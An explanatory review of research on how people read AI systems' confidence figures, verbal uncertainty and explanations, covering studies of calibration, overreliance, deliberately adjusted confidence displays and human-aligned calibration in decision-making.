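Chatbots usually give reasons in fluent prose and no probability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read questions and a model's explanations of its answers, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared people's estimates with the models' internal confidence, taken from the probabilities of the lettered options or, for trivia, from P(True).

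| Model | Internal confidence: AUC (ECE) | People's estimates, ordinary wording: AUC (ECE) | People's estimates, matched wording: AUC (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 (0.104) | 0.589 (0.264) | 0.694 (0.150) |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 (0.154) | 0.602 (0.291) | 0.652 (0.225) |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 (0.141) | 0.593 (0.165) | 0.689 (0.111) |

When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The models' internal confidence contained useful information that was missing from their explanations.

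In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and were either long, short or a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People believed answers less when the wording was less sure, and more when the explanation was longer. But the AUC of their estimates was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentences, so the additional text made answers more convincing without helping people judge whether they were correct.

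To get the "matched wording" figures, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence. This simulates a chatbot whose wording reflects how confident it is. The researchers chose the cut-offs between the three wordings using the same responses, so the results look somewhat better than they would on new ones. For GPT-3.5, though, the average AUC over all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.649. Some improvement was almost inevitable, because people believe "I am sure" more than "I am not sure" and the matched wording ties those words to a useful signal.

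Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matched wording didn't make them more accurate. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they gave a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't have a better one, much like the participants in the income experiment. Someone who could look the answer up or ask an expert might have gained more from the warning.

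The size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from, so readers who expected a generally reliable chatbot were more likely to overestimate its accuracy on these questions.

Readers who rank "somewhat sure" below "sure" may still disagree about what probability either phrase means. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "unlikely" as a probability of up to 33%, but the public doesn't necessarily read its terms as defined. People interpreted them more accurately when the numbers appeared beside the words every time than when they were in a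 separate table. Without a number, official terms such as "very rare" led people to overestimate the risk of side effects from COVID-19 vaccines.

Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend using words and numbers together. But people generally perceive a "5%" risk as smaller than a risk of "1 in 20", and "10 in 200" as larger still, even though all three are equal. A program that gets one in every 20 answers wrong could describe its error rate in any of these ways and be equally well calibrated, but its users might rely on it more or less depending on which it used.

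An answer that expresses no doubt also affects how much people rely on it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Relying on the Unreliable* that language models systematically fail to express uncertainty, which leads people to rely too much on wrong answers.

### Following confidence that is wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering, participants saw advice from a supposed AI, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the researchers classed the confidence as calibrated, but by two points where they classed it as miscalibrated.

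The experiment behind these results comes closer to testing discrimination than to comparing a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one. Fregosi and colleagues call a single piece of advice calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it is the reverse. But a calibrated system would sometimes be right at low confidence and wrong at high confidence. In the eight "calibrated" puzzles, all the good advice was labeled high confidence and all the bad advice low, and in the seven "miscalibrated" puzzles the labels were reversed. The other five puzzles had moderate confidence.

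Every participant saw all three kinds in the same order, so nobody worked with a consistently reliable system. Someone who knew that the strong labels were right only eight times in 15 would have had good reason to ignore them. Everyone also got the same advice on any given puzzle, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles themselves.

The experiment does clearly show that people follow confidence labels in both directions. They accepted wrong advice more readily when it was labelled highly confident, and often rejected correct advice when it was labelled only slightly confident. Fregosi and colleagues describe the second tendency as a bias, but ignoring advice labelled as unsure is reasonable if the label is accurate. The problem here was that the label was inaccurate.

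Confidence figures can mislead people in a similar way when they come from several real systems at once. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) recorded 24 quiz matches in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents from different developers. In one part of each match, a team gave its own answer and then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence figure and an explanation. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One agent wrongly said carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly said nitrogen with 87%.

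Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with the 77.6% they could have reached by always picking the better of the two agents' answers. But when teams said they had revised an answer because of a confidence figure, they were right only 52.3% of the time. They gave this reason for 2.2% of revisions, so the estimate is based on few cases. A likely cause is that 93% from one agent didn't mean the same as 93% from another. Gor and colleagues recommend putting all agents' confidences on a common scale.

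Teams more often relied on whether the agents agreed. This was usually a good guide, but teams sometimes abandoned a right answer when the agents agreed on a wrong one. When one agent made the same mistake as the team, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

In another part of the match, the agents could answer without asking anyone, and a team could mute an agent it no longer wanted to risk using. One team muted its agent immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ with 90% confidence. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have otherwise, although most muting came later than was ideal. Players also got better at choosing between agents that disagreed, picking the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. The matches weren't a controlled experiment,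 so other things may have changed between rounds, but the players apparently learned more from the agents' records than from their confidence figures.

### Changing the figure to suit the reader

If people misread probabilities in a predictable way, a designer could display a different number from the one the system computed. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, based such a correction on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat a stated probability p as if it were

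w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is a number estimated from surveys. With γ = 0.71, the value that Nizri and colleagues used for Americans, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 5% as about 11%. To make someone act as if the chance of rain were 79%, the system therefore has to display about 90%.

They tested this on two tasks. In one, 150 people saw forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. Each participant saw 20 cases. Four groups saw predictions that were uncalibrated, calibrated, or corrected using prospect theory before or after calibration, and a fifth saw corrected predictions paired with random outcomes. The researchers measured the correlation between the predictions shown and people's choices.

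Calibration alone made almost no difference to this correlation. Adding the correction raised it significantly in both tasks, though for loans the correlation wasn't significantly higher than with the correction alone. Participants reported similar trust in every version of the system except the one with random outcomes, which they trusted less.

This is weak evidence that calibration doesn't matter to people. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, not whether they are at the right level, so it could be high even if people followed badly calibrated figures. The original figures were also fairly accurate, with ECEs of 0.089 for rain and 0.064 for loans, so calibration had little to correct. Following predictions more closely also doesn't necessarily mean making better decisions, and Nizri and colleagues don't report whether the correction led to fewer ruined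 picnics or unpaid loans.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used data from thousands of interactions to train a model of how people respond to advice, then used that model to work out how to distort the confidence shown by an AI. In four tasks involving images, text and tables, with hundreds of participants, making the AI look more confident than it was improved both the accuracy of people's final answers and their confidence in them. This may be because people tend to give advice too little weight, and the exaggeration makes up for it. The gain in accuracy matters more, because being surer of an answer is good only if the answer is more likely to be right.

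Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggerated confidence could lead people to accept wrong advice when the stakes are high and they can't detect the distortion. A distortion that suits the average user will also be wrong for someone who takes the numbers literally. The clinic that acts on any answer with a confidence above 0.75 would start acting on answers with a 0.7 chance of being right if the system displayed them as 0.85. Users may also learn that 95% means about 80% and start discounting the figures, and then the designer would have to exaggerate even more. Nizri and colleagues' correction has the same drawbacks, because it replaces a calibrated probability with one that isn't.

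Calibration is still necessary, because a designer who wants people to act as if the chance were 79% has to know that it is 79%.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which nine new participants saw, instead of a confidence figure, a SHAP bar chart explaining how far each fact about a person had pushed the model's prediction up or down. These participants relied on the model about equally at all levels of its confidence, as people had when they saw only its answers. Their final answers were no more accurate and, if anything, slightly less so.

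The chart did contain the missing information, because the model was unsure when the bars pushing up and down nearly cancelled out. But participants would have had to add up the bars, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that they instead looked at the largest one and asked whether it made sense. The largest was often marital status, which seems a sensible reason whether or not the model is sure. Nine people are too few to rule out a useful effect, and a clearer chart might have worked better.

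Larger studies also suggest that explanations can raise reliance indiscriminately. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to detect deception with a model's help. People alone were right 51% of the time, and the model was right 87% of the time. Explanations made people more willing to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Their accuracy rose, but only because the model was so much better than they were. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased reliance without improving joint decisions, and research in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the answer.

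The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people decide whether to check an answer by weighing the effort against the benefit, so an explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem. They tested this with mazes and a simulated AI that suggested an exit. On hard mazes, people who saw explanations were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

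A maze is an unusually favourable case for explanations, though, because anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. A radiologist can't confirm a diagnosis this way from a heat map on a mammogram. The results are therefore better evidence for explanations a person can test than for those that only describe what influenced the model.

Gor and colleagues found a similar pattern in the quiz matches. They looked for features of the agents' explanations that predicted whether an answer was right and whether a team chose it. Coherent reasoning was a good predictor of a right answer, but teams responded more to surface features, such as quotations and words that also appeared in the question. Only the use of specific evidence from the question was among the leading predictors of both. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues, which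 they could compare with the question.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Google PAIR advises designers to consider leaving out confidence if showing it could create mistrust. In experiments, people do think less of uncertain answers. In the logic puzzles, they rated the usefulness of highly confident advice at 2.48 on a scale from 1 to 4, and that of slightly confident advice at 1.87. This drop is partly desirable, since an answer that is likely to be wrong deserves less trust. The remaining question is whether people also lose trust in the system as a whole.

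*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) examined both kinds of trust. The researchers showed 418 people in Britain 15 predictions from a program that looks for skin cancer, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. Beforehand, some participants learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the program's prediction. Others received only a basic introduction, and three more groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions.

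People who learned about the limitations judged individual predictions differently from people who got the basic introduction. Learning about the limitations had no clear effect on answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system once the researchers allowed for how trusting people were to begin with. The particular predictions people saw mattered more than any of the introductions. People's judgements didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which predictions were right.

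In Nizri and colleagues' study, trust ratings also stayed much the same when the displayed probabilities changed. So the little evidence available suggests that doubt about an answer need not damage trust in the system. But none of these experiments followed people for months or let them switch to a rival product that expressed more confidence. Research cited in *U-Lens* (2026) has found that expressions of uncertainty can affect trust as well as reliance and performance, so the wording probably matters.

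Ventura and colleagues also found that people barely distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate. Correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. This somewhat supports the view that trust in a single output is mostly a belief about how likely it is to be right. But the ratings may be so highly correlated only because people tend to give similar answers when asked three similar questions in a row.

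### Confidence that fits the doctor's own

Perfectly calibrated confidence may not be enough for a sensible person to make good decisions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) prove this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* for people who combine a program's confidence with their own. The program's confidence can be right on average but too high or too low in particular cases, depending on what the person already thinks.

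Suppose a program estimates a 0.6 chance of cancer for each of 100 patients and a 0.4 chance for each of another 100. Both estimates are calibrated. A doctor also examines each scan and forms her own suspicion. The table shows how many patients turn out to have cancer.

| Program's confidence | Doctor suspicious | Doctor not suspicious | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
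| 0.4 | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 40 of 100 |

The program gives 0.6 when it detects a bright mark and 0.4 when it doesn't. The doctor can usually tell whether a mark is harmless, but when there is no mark, her impression adds nothing. So among the patients she isn't suspicious about, 24% of those given 0.6 have cancer, compared with 40% of those given 0.4.

Suppose a further test gains 1 if the patient has cancer and loses 0.5 otherwise, so it is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above one in three. Among the patients who don't look suspicious, the doctor should test only those with the lower figure, which gains 20 − 15 = 5. But no sensible doctor would guess that she should test people because the program gave them a lower figure. If she tests only those with the higher figure, she loses 19 − 12 = 7. If she tests everyone in the group, she loses 2, and if she tests nobody, she gains nothing.

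Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez assume that people will always give more weight to a possibility when the program's confidence in it is higher. Their experimental data support this, because people raised their own estimates more when the program's confidence was higher, whatever they had thought beforehand. In three tasks (Art, Sarcasm and Census), the program's confidence was misaligned with people's own in the way the theorem describes, so anyone who responded to it as assumed would have fallen short of the best possible decisions.

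Their remedy is to make the program's confidence rise with the true probability at each level of the person's own confidence, a property they call human alignment. People can then do nearly as well as possible by trusting higher figures more. Multicalibration achieves this if the groups are defined by the person's confidence. In the example, the program would replace 0.6 with 0.96 when the doctor is suspicious and 0.24 when she isn't. She would have to give her opinion first, and the program's developers would need a record of how often she, or doctors like her, had been right. A new doctor has no such record, and an experienced one may change how she reads scans after working with the program.

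Another approach is to help people judge how likely their own answers are to be right. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested three ways to do this: asking people to consider why their answer might be wrong, asking them to think of it as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. The first and third worked, though people found the first tiring and liked it less. In a later experiment with AI advice, people whose self-confidence had been calibrated performed better and rejected less correct advice, but accepted wrong advice as often as before. Learning that they are often wrong gives people a reason to listen to advice, but doesn't help them recognize when that advice is wrong.
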